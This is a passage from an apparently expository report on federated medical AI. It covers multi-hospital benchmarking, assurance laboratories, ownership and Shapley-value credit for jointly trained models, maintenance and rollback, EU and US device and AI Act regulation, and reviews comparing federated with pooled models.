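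3. **Submit models.** Each model owner packages a model in the same format and checks that it runs. The committee decides whether to accept it.
4. **Run the models.** The hospital downloads a model, verifies that it is the registered version, approves it and runs it locally. The third package compares its outputs with the hospital's labels.
5. **Release the scores.** The hospital reviews its scores and approves the upload. The server combines them with the other hospitals' scores and shares them according to the committee's policy.

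In an earlier design paper, *MedPerf*, Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2021) add that new code should run without network access and with only limited access to the hospital's files. This would prevent a model from sending records out, even if its developer had hidden code to do so. The scores contain far less information about patients than the weight updates hospitals exchange in training.

These approvals protect patients but also give three parties a chance to suppress a poor result. A hospital can refuse to upload its scores. The committee controls who sees the combined results, and a model's owner may have a say in whether others see its results. MedPerf leaves these rules to each committee, so hospitals A to D would still need their own agreement to publish.

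MedPerf also left the protection of the model largely to its owner as of 2023.

### Testing 41 models at 32 hospitals

The largest published use of this approach is the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge, a competition to outline brain tumours on MRI scans. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 round, which drew on the network of hospitals that had earlier trained a tumour model together at 71 sites.

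The developers trained their models on 1,251 public cases. The organisers then sent 41 models, five new and 36 from an earlier competition, to 32 institutions on six continents, which together held 2,625 test cases. Twenty-four of the institutions had contributed no training data. The organisers had no access to the test scans during the competition.

The models did well on average, and the top-ranked one had a median Dice score above 0.9 at most institutions. Two experts outlining the same tumour agree with an average score of about 0.83, so there was little room for improvement on typical cases. But every model did noticeably worse at some institutions, and scores varied much more between institutions than between the best models. A hospital would therefore have gained little by choosing the top-ranked model over the next few, compared with learning how any of them performed on its own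 scans.

Failures also occurred at institutions that had contributed data from other patients to the training set, so a hospital that helped train a model still needs to test it. Zenk and colleagues examined scans with poor scores and found that the top-ranked model had mistaken other diseases for swelling around the tumour, missed small spots of tumour away from the main mass, and marked parts of the tumour's core almost at random.

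The researchers could examine only the scans that institutions were able to share, and they had little information about the patients or scanners behind the rest, so it was easier to show where the models failed than why. Hospitals that run such a test should record basic facts about each case, such as the scanner model and the patient's age group, and break down their scores by these facts before sending them.

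Some of the apparent failures were errors in the labels. After the competition, 16 institutions shared 1,201 test cases with the organisers, one of whom checked them by eye. In 125 cases (10.4%), the expert outline had a major error, such as an empty or badly drawn mask. Excluding these cases hardly changed the results.

The errors were easiest to find where a good model disagreed with the label. The 20% of cases with the lowest Dice scores contained 54.4% of the major errors. Sorting by Dice score is an easy way to decide which labels to check first, but a hospital that corrects only the lowest-scoring cases will overestimate the model's accuracy, because it will miss any label errors that the model shares. The hospital should also check a random sample.

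The labelling method may have favoured the models in another way. The institutions in the network made their outlines by correcting the output of three existing models. A tired radiologist may leave a plausible but wrong outline as it is, and a new model of similar design would then score well for repeating the old one's mistake. Zenk and colleagues did not measure this effect, but hospitals could by having experts outline a few dozen scans from scratch.

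Most of the work was getting the software to run. Setting up all the sites took several weeks of emails, log files and video calls, even after a trial at a few of them. Running all 41 models on 100 patients took only 86 hours on one graphics processor. Five institutions could run only some of the models, partly because older models did not work on their graphics hardware. Missing results can distort a ranking, so the organisers excluded four institutions from the ranking.

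### Testing one model in one health system

A single health system can run a similar test on its own. *ClinValAI* (Ramwala, Lowry and colleagues, 2024) describes software for doing so in a hospital's cloud account. The developer supplies a packaged model, and the hospital runs it without giving the developer access to any images. The software checks that the images are complete before the run and looks for missing scores afterwards.

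Ramwala and colleagues used it to test Mirai, a model that predicts a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a mammogram. They took 26,449 examinations of 14,291 patients from four facilities in the University of Washington's health system, and used a state cancer registry to identify who later developed cancer. Patients developed cancer within five years of 543 examinations (2.1%), almost the same rate as the complication at hospitals A to D.

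Mirai's AUROC for cancer within five years was 0.70 at Washington, below the 0.75 to 0.82 range in seven earlier test groups. Part of the gap seems to come from tumours that were already visible. When Ramwala and colleagues removed the 70 examinations followed by a diagnosis within six months, the AUROC was 0.68 at Washington and ranged from 0.68 to 0.75 in the other groups. A single AUROC combines detecting cancers that are already present with predicting future ones, which is harder.

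Mirai's calibration over five years was reasonable on the full set of examinations, with the average predicted risk within 0.1 percentage points of the observed 2.1%. Removing early diagnoses took away 70 of the 88 first-year cancers but left the predictions unchanged, so overestimation was almost inevitable. Mirai then predicted about six times the observed risk for that year. This is a reason not to read Mirai's first-year score as the risk of a new cancer, but it doesn't show that the original predictions were six times too high.

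The team found no significant differences in performance by age, race or breast density. This is less reassuring than it seems, because only 31 of the examinations followed by cancer came from Black patients and 33 from Asian patients. The team also reported only a combined result for the four facilities, so a problem at one could have gone unnoticed.

Most tests of this kind also leave out patients the model cannot score. Here, the software excluded examinations that lacked the images Mirai needs. If a clinic often produces incomplete sets, the model will fail to score many of its patients, and the AUROC won't reflect that. Hospital D should report how many admissions the model could not score alongside how well it scored the rest.

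### Keeping the model or the test patients secret

EscrowAI keeps a company's model hidden in a secure enclave. Healthcare Innovation's *Morehouse, Mount Sinai Turn to Collaboration Platform for Rapid AI Development* (2025) reports that Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta and the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York are using it to test models on records of patients with chronic heart failure. The schools prepared their data to a shared specification, and the data include patients' social circumstances as well as clinical details. A developer can therefore see whether a model works at institutions that serve many patients with few resources.

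BeeKeeperAI says its product EscrowAI cuts the time to test a model from months to days, but the announcement included no test results. An enclave also does not speed up preparing the records.

Other projects use sequestered test data, which are patient records that developers may not see and so can't tune their models to. Developers submit a model, and the organisation that holds the records runs it and returns a score.

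The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a US government-funded repository based at the University of Chicago, began in 2020 with images of Covid patients. It publishes about 80% of the images it receives and holds back the rest. To keep the published and held-back parts similar, it groups patients by characteristics such as age, sex, race and type of scan, then divides each group between the two parts. All of a patient's images go to the same part.

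Testing models on hidden patients in a central repository gives every developer the same test, with the same labels and on the same machines, which a federated test can't guarantee. But developers learn a little about the hidden patients from each score, so a team that submits 50 versions can slowly tune a model to images it has never seen. The repository has to limit attempts or replace the test patients from time to time.

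The other weakness is that the test is easy because its patients are similar to those in the training data. MIDRC's sequestered images mostly come from the same hospitals as its public ones, so a developer who trains on the public images is mostly testing the model on new patients at familiar hospitals, the first row of the table of tests above. To test a model at an unfamiliar hospital, MIDRC would have to sequester all of that hospital's images.

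### The dispute over assurance laboratories

Many hospitals cannot run any of these tests themselves. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals, universities and technology companies, wanted specialised laboratories to run them instead. In a December 2023 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, several of its leaders and two federal officials proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories". A developer would send a model to a laboratory, which would test it on records from varied groups of patients and report the results in a standard form. Hospital E could then read a report instead of running its own study of every product.

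Critics objected mainly to who would run the laboratories. The institutions with enough data and staff are mostly large academic hospitals, and many of them develop AI models or invest in companies that do. These hospitals would be judging their competitors and sometimes their own partners. In 2024 several Republican members of Congress raised these conflicts of interest with the Food and Drug Administration. They also worried that large companies in CHAI could shape rules that small ones would struggle to meet.

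CHAI replied that it would certify laboratories and not test models itself. Its draft rules required each laboratory to disclose any conflict of interest with a developer and built on an international standard for testing laboratories. Supporters also pointed out that most small hospitals would otherwise have to rely on the developer's own figures, where the conflict of interest is larger.

The project at Morehouse and Mount Sinai shows the limits of disclosure. According to Healthcare Innovation, it was the first working deployment certified under CHAI's scheme, and Mount Sinai's medical school is an investor in BeeKeeperAI. Nobody hid the investment. But a testing company earns money from the developers whose models it tests, and it might lose customers if it often published bad results. Hospital E can learn about such an incentive through disclosure, but the incentive remains. A stronger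 rule would bar a laboratory from testing models in which it or its owners have a financial interest, and would have hospitals or a public body pay for the tests.

The original plan lost some official support in 2025, when the Trump administration distanced itself from CHAI, and use of a certified provider was still voluntary at the end of that year. Researchers have not settled who should do the work instead. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a 2026 review, found that external evaluation was among the least discussed topics in the literature. The sources that did address it suggested governing bodies or independent expert committees as outside validators. Hospital E should therefore use a laboratory's report to rule out bad products, and ask who paid for it.

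### Should local tests replace external validation?

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that good results at a few other hospitals, even from an independent test, are too little evidence of how well a model will work at the hospital that wants to use it. Researchers usually choose the test hospitals because their data are available, rather than because they resemble the places where doctors will use the model.

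They add that some models should not work everywhere. A model that predicts readmission depends on how a hospital discharges patients and records their care. They write that if it worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible. Its usefulness also depends on how local staff respond to its alarms, which tests at other hospitals cannot measure. They want each hospital to test a model on its own past records, run it silently, adjust it if necessary, and repeat the tests for as long as it is in use.

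Two of the authors, Michael Pencina and Nigam Shah, also signed the proposal for assurance laboratories two months later. The two ideas are compatible if laboratories screen models and hospitals make the final check, but a laboratory's certificate would then mean less than its name suggests.

There is good evidence that a model's performance varies from place to place. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting death from Covid that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUROC was 0.77, but the expected range at a new hospital was 0.63 to 0.87. Deaths there could range from about a quarter to almost twice the number predicted. Hospital E would still not know where it falls in these ranges after one more successful test elsewhere.

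Van Calster and colleagues draw a milder conclusion. They want tests at many hospitals as well as a local one, because a hospital can judge from the spread of results how much could go wrong. Their position seems better. Hospital E needs a reason to spend months on this model rather than another, and it can't get one from local tests it hasn't run yet. A model that failed at Hospital D for reasons nobody understands is a poor candidate, even if its developers promise to adjust it.

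Local tests are also limited by the small number of cases. If hospital E admits 6,000 patients a year, it sees about 120 complications. Two years of past records would give a margin of error of about 0.05 on sensitivity. A three-month silent run would include about 30 cases and give a margin of 0.14. That is long enough to check whether laboratory results reach the model on time and how many alarms the model raises each day, but too short to measure sensitivity precisely.

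If E adjusts the model after the silent run, it needs later patients, not the same ones, to show that the adjustment worked. A small hospital that keeps adjusting the model may therefore never have enough cases to test any version properly. E should start with the simplest change, such as a new alarm threshold, and change the model's weights only if its past records show a clear failure.

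## Owning, releasing and maintaining the trained model

Hospital D has tested the model, and hospital E wants to use it. A, B and C each have a copy of the weights, because the university sent them a new version in every training round. If the four hospitals never settled who owns the model, A, B and C could each argue that it has the right to sell its copy. Hospitals should agree on ownership before training starts, when nobody yet knows whose records will matter most.

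There are few precedents for deciding who owns a jointly trained model. Peltonen and Chomutare consider a model trained on data from six institutions in five countries. They find that current proposals either ignore who holds the rights to it or offer simple answers that a university's licensing office would probably find fault with.

### Terms to settle before training

Lawyers separate the intellectual property each partner brings to a project from what the project creates. For example, Hospital A's training code existed before the project, while the model's weights are new. The model can't run without the part of that code that prepares its inputs. If A licensed the code only for the length of the project, A could later stop Hospital B from using a model that B partly owns.

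It is unclear whether copyright protects a trained model's weights, because copyright covers human creative work and an algorithm produces the weights. Owners therefore rely mostly on secrecy and on contracts, which bind only those who sign them.

| Term | Question | A workable answer for A to D |
|---|---|---|
| Existing property | May the others keep using A's code? | Yes, for as long as they use the model |
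| New property | Who owns the weights, later versions and local adjustments? | One of the four arrangements below |
| Weights | Who receives a copy? | A, B and C to train, D to test, and anyone else only if all four agree |
| Commercial use | May one member sell the model? | Only under a licence that all four approve, with an agreed split of the income |
| Publication | May a member block a paper? | No, but it gets the same 30 days as for test results |
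| Outside hospitals | On what terms may E use the model? | At cost, if E reports how well it works there |
| Departure | What happens to the model if C leaves? | C keeps the current version for its own patients, and the others drop C's records at the next retraining |

A company may ask for more than 30 days before publication, because in Europe publishing a paper before applying for a patent usually rules out the patent.

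### Four ways to own a model

Under **joint ownership**, the hospitals own the weights together. The standard grant agreement for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, makes this the default when partners create a result together and nobody can separate their contributions, which describes federated weights well. Unless the partners agree otherwise, any owner may then grant an outsider a non-exclusive licence if it gives the others 45 days' notice and fair compensation, so Hospital B could license the model to E over A's objection. American patent law lets each co-owner license a patent without paying the others. Since the defaults differ, the hospitals should write their own rule.

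If **the coordinator owns the model**, hospital E has to deal only with the university. The UK's model agreement for non-commercial clinical trials similarly gives most new rights to the trial's sponsor, often a university. However, the university could later sell an exclusive licence to a company, and the hospitals would then have to pay to use a model they trained. They can prevent this with permanent licences for themselves and a veto over exclusive deals.

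**A company can own the model and license it back to the hospital.** In 2018 DeepMind, Google's AI company, and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London published results for a model that reads eye scans. If the model passed trials and gained approval, Moorfields could use it free at its 30 sites for an initial five years. Such a deal suits a hospital that can't fund a product itself, but it leaves open what the hospital will pay after the free period. The hospital also gets nothing if the company drops the project.

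**Open release** lets anyone download the weights. Researchers at Moorfields and University College London released the weights of RETFound, a model trained on 1.6 million retinal images, under a licence that forbids commercial use. Outsiders can test an open model without asking permission, but its owners can't recall it after finding a fault. A free download also doesn't come with technical support or a regulator's approval. Google publishes the weights of MedGemma, for example, but users must obtain any necessary authorisation before using it on patients.

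University ownership, with permanent licences and a veto, seems to fit A to D best. E would have one office to negotiate with, and no hospital would depend on A. Open release would be attractive later if an expert confirms that the weights reveal nothing about patients.

### Mayo Clinic and Microsoft

In 2026 Mayo Clinic and Microsoft agreed to build a large model for clinical reasoning, dividing the roles differently from DeepMind and Moorfields. Mayo Clinic will own the model and supply de-identified records and medical expertise, while Microsoft will supply engineering and cloud computing. Athni (2026), in *Academic Medical Centers Partner with Industry for Co-Development of Clinical AI*, reports that Mayo will validate the model in its own clinics before Microsoft distributes it to other health systems through its cloud service.

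The partners announced no price, licence terms or division of revenue, so it is hard to judge how much Mayo's ownership is worth. Mayo would have little control over the model if Microsoft set the price and had exclusive distribution rights for ten years, but a great deal if Mayo could end the arrangement or approve each customer.

Mayo will also use its own patients to validate a product it owns, so a small rural hospital would still need evidence from hospitals more like itself.

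Customers will use the model through an online interface, sending patient data to Microsoft's servers and receiving answers without holding the weights. This protects the model from copying, but a hospital can't keep running a version that Microsoft has retired. The hospital's contract should name the version, require notice of any change and allow enough time to test the replacement.

Other hospitals are making similar long commitments. Mass General Brigham, for example, has a ten-year collaboration with GE HealthCare on imaging AI. Athni expects questions about ownership, revenue sharing and conflicts of interest to become more pressing as these deals become more common.

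### Dividing credit with Shapley values

If the model earns money, hospitals A, B and C need a way to divide the income. Dividing it by number of records would give A 53%, B 33% and C 13%. But C's records might improve the model in ways that A's and B's do not. The Shapley value, a method the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953, bases each participant's share on what it adds to the result.

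Suppose the hospitals measure how many percentage points of sensitivity each possible group would gain over their current risk score:

| Hospitals that train | Improvement |
|---|---|
| A | 6 |
| B | 4 |
| C | 1 |
| A and B | 8 |
| A and C | 9 |
| B and C | 6 |
| A, B and C | 12 |

Now imagine the hospitals joining one at a time, and credit each with the improvement it brings on arrival. The credit depends on the order, so the method averages over all six orders:

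| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| **Average** | **6** | **3.5** | **2.5** |

For any number of hospitals $n$, the share of hospital $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

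where $N$ is the set of all the hospitals, $S$ is a group that joined before $i$, and $v$ is the improvement a group achieves.

C gets 2.5 points although it achieves only 1 alone. It has too few patients to train a good model, but it adds 3 points to A's model and 4 to the model that A and B train together. B's share falls below the 4 points it achieves alone because its patients partly duplicate A's.

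B might object to that, but no division would satisfy everyone. B could insist on at least 4, and A and C could insist on the 9 they achieve without B, but those claims total 13 and there are only 12 to share. B still has good reason to take part, because it gets to use a model with the full 12-point improvement whatever its share of the money.

A hospital can game the method. Suppose B enters one of its clinics as a separate member with a copy of the same records. The copy adds nothing to the model, but the combined share of B and its clinic rises from 3.5 to about 3.67 because one of the two is now more likely to join early, when B's records add most. The same trick would cut C's share from 2.5 to 2, since C adds most when it joins late. Hospitals can also argue over the choice of test patients, because records that resemble A's will earn more credit if most of those patients come from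 A.

The number of training runs needed for the calculation grows quickly with the number of hospitals. Three hospitals need seven runs, one for each possible group of hospitals, and ten need 1,023. At about 11 hours each, the length of FLIP's run between the UK and Thailand, 1,023 runs would take more than 15 months one after another. A network of 38 hospitals would need about 275 billion runs. Researchers can reduce the number by sampling some of the orders in which hospitals could join or by reusing the updates from a single run, but the resulting shares are estimates.

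Even the exact method depends on noisy measurements. Each sensitivity estimate, based on roughly 300 held-out cases at A, B and C, has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, which is more than C's whole share. Testing all the models on the same patients reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it. D also receives nothing under this method, although it ran the most important test. The hospitals would do better to pay each member a fixed sum for its work first, then use Shapley values, if at all, as a rough guide to dividing what is left.

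### Releasing a version and keeping it working

The university should release the model with a version record that lists the digital fingerprint of the weights, the training code, the frozen datasets, the hospitals that took part, the test results at each hospital and the patients the model is intended for. If a doctor at E reports a strange prediction two years later, the university can use this record to reproduce it.

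**Local adjustment.** Suppose hospital E changes only the alarm threshold, because its nurses can't respond to so many alarms. E records the new threshold as a local version, so that nobody confuses its results with D's. If E retrains the weights on its own patients, it has a different, untested model.

E can monitor some measures every day, such as the number of alarms and missing test results, without knowing which patients developed the complication. At D's alarm rate, E's 500 admissions a month would produce about 57 alarms. If E suddenly gets 150, or half its lactate results go missing, something has probably changed in the laboratory or the software.

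Checking sensitivity takes longer. E sees about 30 complications every three months, and a model with a sensitivity of 0.80 should catch 24 of them. E might decide to investigate whenever the model catches 19 or fewer. A healthy model would set off this check by chance about once in 40 quarters. If sensitivity fell to 0.60, the check would detect it in a given quarter about 70% of the time. E should send its counts to the university, because a drop at E alone points to a local cause, while a drop at every hospital means the model needs an update. (When doctors act on the alarms and prevent complications, these counts become harder to interpret.)

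**Updates.** The university retrains the model on newer records, D tests it again on patients admitted since the last test, and each user runs the new version silently beside the old one before switching. An update can raise average performance but make the model worse at one hospital, so E should be free to refuse it for a fixed period.

**Rollback.** E keeps the previous version of the model installed, together with the code that prepares its inputs, and practises switching back. Switching back won't help if the laboratory has changed its units, because both versions will receive wrong values. E then has to turn the model off, and someone on duty at night needs the authority to do so.

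### Withdrawing a hospital's contribution

Hospital C may leave the group and ask the others to remove what the model learned from its patients' data. Whether the law requires this depends partly on whether the model's weights are personal data, but the contract can require removal either way.

Retraining the model from scratch on the 65,000 admissions at A and B is the sure way to remove the influence of C's data. This requires a full training run and another test at D, and the new model may do worse on patients like C's.

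Machine unlearning aims to get a similar result with less work. The university can't subtract C's updates from the weights, because A and B trained each round from an average that already included C. One approach replays the saved updates of A and B without C's, and corrects them with a few short rounds of training. This is faster than starting again, but the result only approximates a model trained without C's records, and it is hard to prove that none of C's influence remains. Secure aggregation prevents this replay, because the university never saw any hospital's individual updates.

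A planned yearly retraining is the practical way to handle most departures, and it also suits individual patients who withdraw consent. The agreement should oblige every user, including E, to replace the old version within a set time, because retraining at the university does not change the copies already in use. If C's records turn out to be unlawful or badly wrong, the hospitals should switch the model off until they have a clean version.

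### Who acts as manufacturer

Software that predicts a complication and prompts treatment is often a medical device, and regulators then expect one organisation, the manufacturer, to be responsible for it. The manufacturer keeps the technical file, investigates complaints and reports serious incidents. Four hospitals with a shared contract can't easily do this together, so they need to appoint one of the hospitals, the university or a company as the manufacturer.

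In the United States, some decision-support software is exempt from device regulation if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis of its recommendations. A network that outputs only a risk score is unlikely to qualify for this exemption. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats an organisation that specifies a device and sells it under its own name as the manufacturer, even if somebody else builds it. The agency has mostly not regulated hospitals that build software for their own patients, but supplying the model to hospital E makes the project look much more like a manufacturer.

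In the EU, the manufacturer is whoever makes a device, or has it made, and markets it under its own name. Most software that guides treatment needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale. Hospitals don't need this certificate for devices they make and use themselves if they meet strict conditions. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, these include that no equivalent device is on the market and that the hospital does not transfer the device to another legal entity.

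That second condition is hard to meet with federated learning. If all five hospitals were in the EU, A could not give the model to E as an in-house device. It is unclear whether even A, B and C could each call the model their own, since the weights pass between them in every round.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would relax the ban by letting a hospital pass an in-house device to another hospital if this served patient safety or public health. Both hospitals would have to keep the device traceable. Under the version for diagnostic tests, which LabMed presents alongside the current text, the receiving hospital would also report any incident to the supplier. Some commentators reported that the Commission would also drop the condition about equivalent devices, but according to its own summary, it would do so only for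 diagnostic tests. If a company already sold a suitable model for the same complication, E might therefore still be unable to use A's model.

The proposal is not yet law. Parliament's health committee largely kept it, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the full Parliament would vote in December. The Council, which represents the member states, must also agree.

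### Approving changes in advance

Yearly retraining would be impractical if every new version needed a full review. The FDA therefore lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely risks and benefits. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

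For hospitals A to D, the plan might allow yearly retraining on the same predictors, provided that sensitivity on D's newest patients falls by no more than an agreed margin. Adding a new blood test or using the model for children would fall outside the plan and might need a new application. If E retrained the weights by itself, the plan would not cover that either, and E might become a manufacturer.

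The EU's device rules have no full equivalent yet. Under the Commission's proposal, notified bodies would sort changes into those a manufacturer can make freely, those it must report first and those that need approval. A manufacturer and its notified body could also agree on a change control plan. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* reads this as preparation for AI that changes after approval.

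### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties to those in the medical device rules. A medical AI system is high-risk under the Act if a notified body must assess it as a device, and the law firm Taylor Wessing expects the vast majority to meet that condition. Manufacturers of high-risk systems will have to meet requirements on data quality, human oversight, record-keeping and monitoring. Hospitals that use these systems will also have duties, such as assigning trained staff to oversee them.

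Lawmakers postponed the dates in 2026 because technical standards were late. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the current timetable:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's general rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage |
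| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, including most medical AI |

By October 2026, standardisation bodies had published only one of the expected standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. A manufacturer that follows the official standards is presumed to comply, so until the rest are published, hospitals cannot be sure what evidence a notified body will accept.

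The requirements could still shrink. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) allows the European Commission to limit an AI Act duty where product law already gives equal protection. The Commission's separate proposal on medical devices would make the device rules the main framework and apply the AI Act to devices only in part. A consortium that hopes to release a model in 2028 should plan for both sets of rules and not count on any reduction.

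### Who pays after the grant ends

Funders usually pay to build a model, but the costs of running it continue for as long as doctors use it. The Nordic and Baltic network's grant ended in 2025. Peltonen and Chomutare advise partners to make sure, before writing any code, that they can afford to maintain the system. The training software may also need replacing, since several engines no longer have developers.

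Monitoring takes regular staff time. Athni reports that Intermountain Health, a US hospital group, worked with Microsoft and the company Arize AI to create a platform for building, deploying and monitoring AI. The platform reportedly saves about 40 hours of technical work per product each quarter. If so, a hospital without such tools might spend at least 160 more hours a year on each model.

Suppose upkeep for the four hospitals costs $400,000 a year:

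| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Hub and security | $80,000 |
| Part of a data manager's time at each hospital | $120,000 |
| Retraining and testing | $60,000 |
| Regulatory work and incident reports | $140,000 |

With four equal payments of $100,000, D would pay eight times as much as A for each admission in the project. Charging by admissions would cut D's bill to $25,000 and raise A's to $200,000, and A might then ask for more votes. Outside users could pay most of the cost instead. Twenty hospitals like E, paying $15,000 each, would bring in $300,000, but only if the model is good enough for them to keep paying and the university can support them all.

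A company could maintain the model and recover the cost from sales. It would bring regulatory staff that hospitals lack, but it would set the price and could stop supporting a model with few customers. A health ministry or insurer could pay for maintenance as it pays for other shared services, though a budget cut would put the model at risk in every hospital that uses it.

Hospital D could be unable to afford a model it helped create. A free licence to the weights would not be enough, because D also needs updates, technical support and a connection to its record system. If a company takes over the model, the hospitals should ask for free or at-cost use that includes updates and lasts as long as the company sells it. Any price D pays should reflect its size.

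The hospitals should also plan for the company to fail or lose interest. An independent agent can hold the weights, code and technical file, and release them to the hospitals if support ends. The hospitals would then need someone who can run the model and take over as manufacturer. Part of each year's income should therefore go into a reserve to pay for a few months of monitoring while they find a successor or switch the model off.

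## Evidence on performance at new hospitals

Hospital E wants to know whether a model trained at several hospitals will work better on its patients than a model trained at one. Studies of joint training deal with three separate questions, and a good answer to one says little about the others:

| Question | Models to compare | Where to test them |
|---|---|---|
| Does a hospital gain by joining? | The joint model and the hospital's own | Held-out patients at A to D |
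| Does keeping records at each hospital cost accuracy? | Federated and pooled | Held-out patients at A to D |
| Does joint training help an outsider? | Joint and single-hospital | Patients at E |

Most studies test a model only on held-out patients from member hospitals, because those patients are already available and bringing in an outside hospital takes months. The largest review, *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models* (Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026), covered 160 articles. Of these, 74 split their patients at random, 23 split them in some other way, such as by date or by hospital, and 26 reused the training patients for testing. Only 23 tested the model on a separate dataset.

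### What the reviews found

Diniz and colleagues collected 8,149 comparisons between "decentralised" models and their alternatives. Of the 710 decentralised models, 557 were federated. The rest included peer-to-peer models and ensembles, which average the predictions of models that each hospital trained alone.

| Measure | Pooled beat decentralised | Decentralised beat single-hospital |
|---|---|---|
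| Accuracy | 78% | 83% |
| Dice score | 78% | 72% |
| AUROC | 51% | 82% |
| Specificity (share of healthy patients not flagged) | 54% | 76% |

So joining usually helps a member hospital, and pooled models outperform federated ones mainly on measures that depend on an alarm threshold. This may be because federated models rank patients about as well as pooled ones but predict risks that are slightly too high or too low, the explanation Diniz and colleagues favour. If they are right, a hospital could recover some of the lost performance by choosing its own threshold.

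The percentages count a lead of 0.001 the same as a lead of 0.1. Where both kinds of model did well, the pooled models' median lead was only about one percentage point. The review also reports much larger gains for decentralised models over single-hospital models, with medians of 7.6 points on AUROC and 27 on sensitivity, but these come only from cases where the single-hospital model scored below 0.80 and the decentralised model scored above 0.80. Selecting cases this way guarantees a gain and favours those where chance made the gain larger.

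The 8,149 comparisons are also worth far fewer than 8,149 independent experiments. One article on autism contributed 200 comparisons from two models, while an article on lung cancer contributed one. Suppose a team tests one federated and one pooled model at ten hospitals on five measures. That makes 50 comparisons, but if the team tuned the pooled model more carefully, it may win nearly all of them for that single reason. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent comparisons as

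$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the total, $m$ is the number per article and $\rho$ is the correlation between comparisons from the same article. With about 51 per article and a correlation of 0.5 (a guess, since nobody has measured it), 8,149 comparisons carry as much information as about 310. Diniz and colleagues did repeat their analysis without the article that contributed the most, and the percentages mostly moved by less than ten points. That rules out a single dominant article but leaves the general problem.

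The reviewers did not attempt a meta-analysis, because the studies were too different. They also did not check whether researchers had left bad results unpublished. Their search ended on 28 March 2024, so the review misses more than two years of work despite its 2026 date.

A smaller review, *Federated Learning-Based Model for Predicting Mortality* (Tahir, Jung and colleagues, 2025), did combine results statistically. It found nine studies that compared federated and pooled models for predicting death. The average AUROC was 0.81 for federated models (95% interval 0.76 to 0.85) and 0.82 for pooled ones (0.77 to 0.86), but results for both types varied widely between studies. One study supplied 1.2 million of the 1.4 million patients, and Tahir and colleagues judged four of the nine studies to be at high risk of bias.

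The federated model beat the pooled one in all three studies that used logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted risk factors. Chance or a poorly tuned pooled model seems a likelier explanation than a real advantage, because federated averaging can at best approximate the fit of logistic regression to pooled records. None of the nine studies reported calibration, and all tested their models internally, so the meta-analysis provides no evidence about how the models would perform at hospital E.

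A later study of surgical patients, a subject close to the example, supports the same conclusion. *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* (2025) compared the two methods at two University of Florida centres. The methods performed about equally on every outcome except a long stay in intensive care, where the federated model scored slightly higher (0.90 against 0.89).

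### Two early collaborations

Two large projects persuaded many researchers that federated learning works in medicine. In the first, EXAM, 20 institutions trained a model to predict how much oxygen Covid patients would need, using chest X-rays, vital signs and blood tests. *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients* (Flores, Dayan and colleagues, 2021) reported an average AUROC above 0.92, 16% better than models trained at a single hospital, and a 38% gain in "generalisability", meaning average performance on other hospitals' patients.

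The 38% doesn't measure performance at new hospitals, because the federated model had already trained on some patients from every hospital in the comparison. The single-hospital models were tested at hospitals whose patients they had not trained on. The comparison shows that using a model from another hospital is risky, but it favoured the federated model at every test site. The team also tested the finished model at hospitals outside the group, but the 38% doesn't come from those tests.

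The second project trained the brain tumour model on 6,314 cases from 71 sites. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model outlined the part of the tumour that surgeons aim to remove 33% better than a model trained on public scans, and the whole tumour 23% better. The public model was a weak baseline because it was trained on far fewer patients and hospitals. A model trained on pooled scans from all 71 sites would have been a fairer comparison, but the purpose of the project was to avoid pooling them.

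### Tests at hospitals left out of training

Early external tests were often too small to be conclusive. *Federated Learning for Thyroid Ultrasound Image Analysis to Protect Personal Information* (2021) compared federated and pooled models trained on data from six institutions, then tested them on 100 images from a seventh. With 50 cancers and 50 benign nodules, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of nearly 0.09, which is larger than most differences between models in this field.

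**Lung scans in Germany.** RACOON's federated training run included a more useful test. Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world federated learning in radiology*, trained models at six university hospitals to outline three kinds of lung damage on CT scans. At three of the hospitals, radiologists had drawn the outlines by hand. The team left out each of these three in turn, trained on the other two, and tested at the one left out:

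| What the test hospital uses | Average Dice score (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| A federated model from the other two | 0.42 (0.37–0.46) |
| The same model, averaged with the hospital's own | 0.46 (0.41–0.50) |
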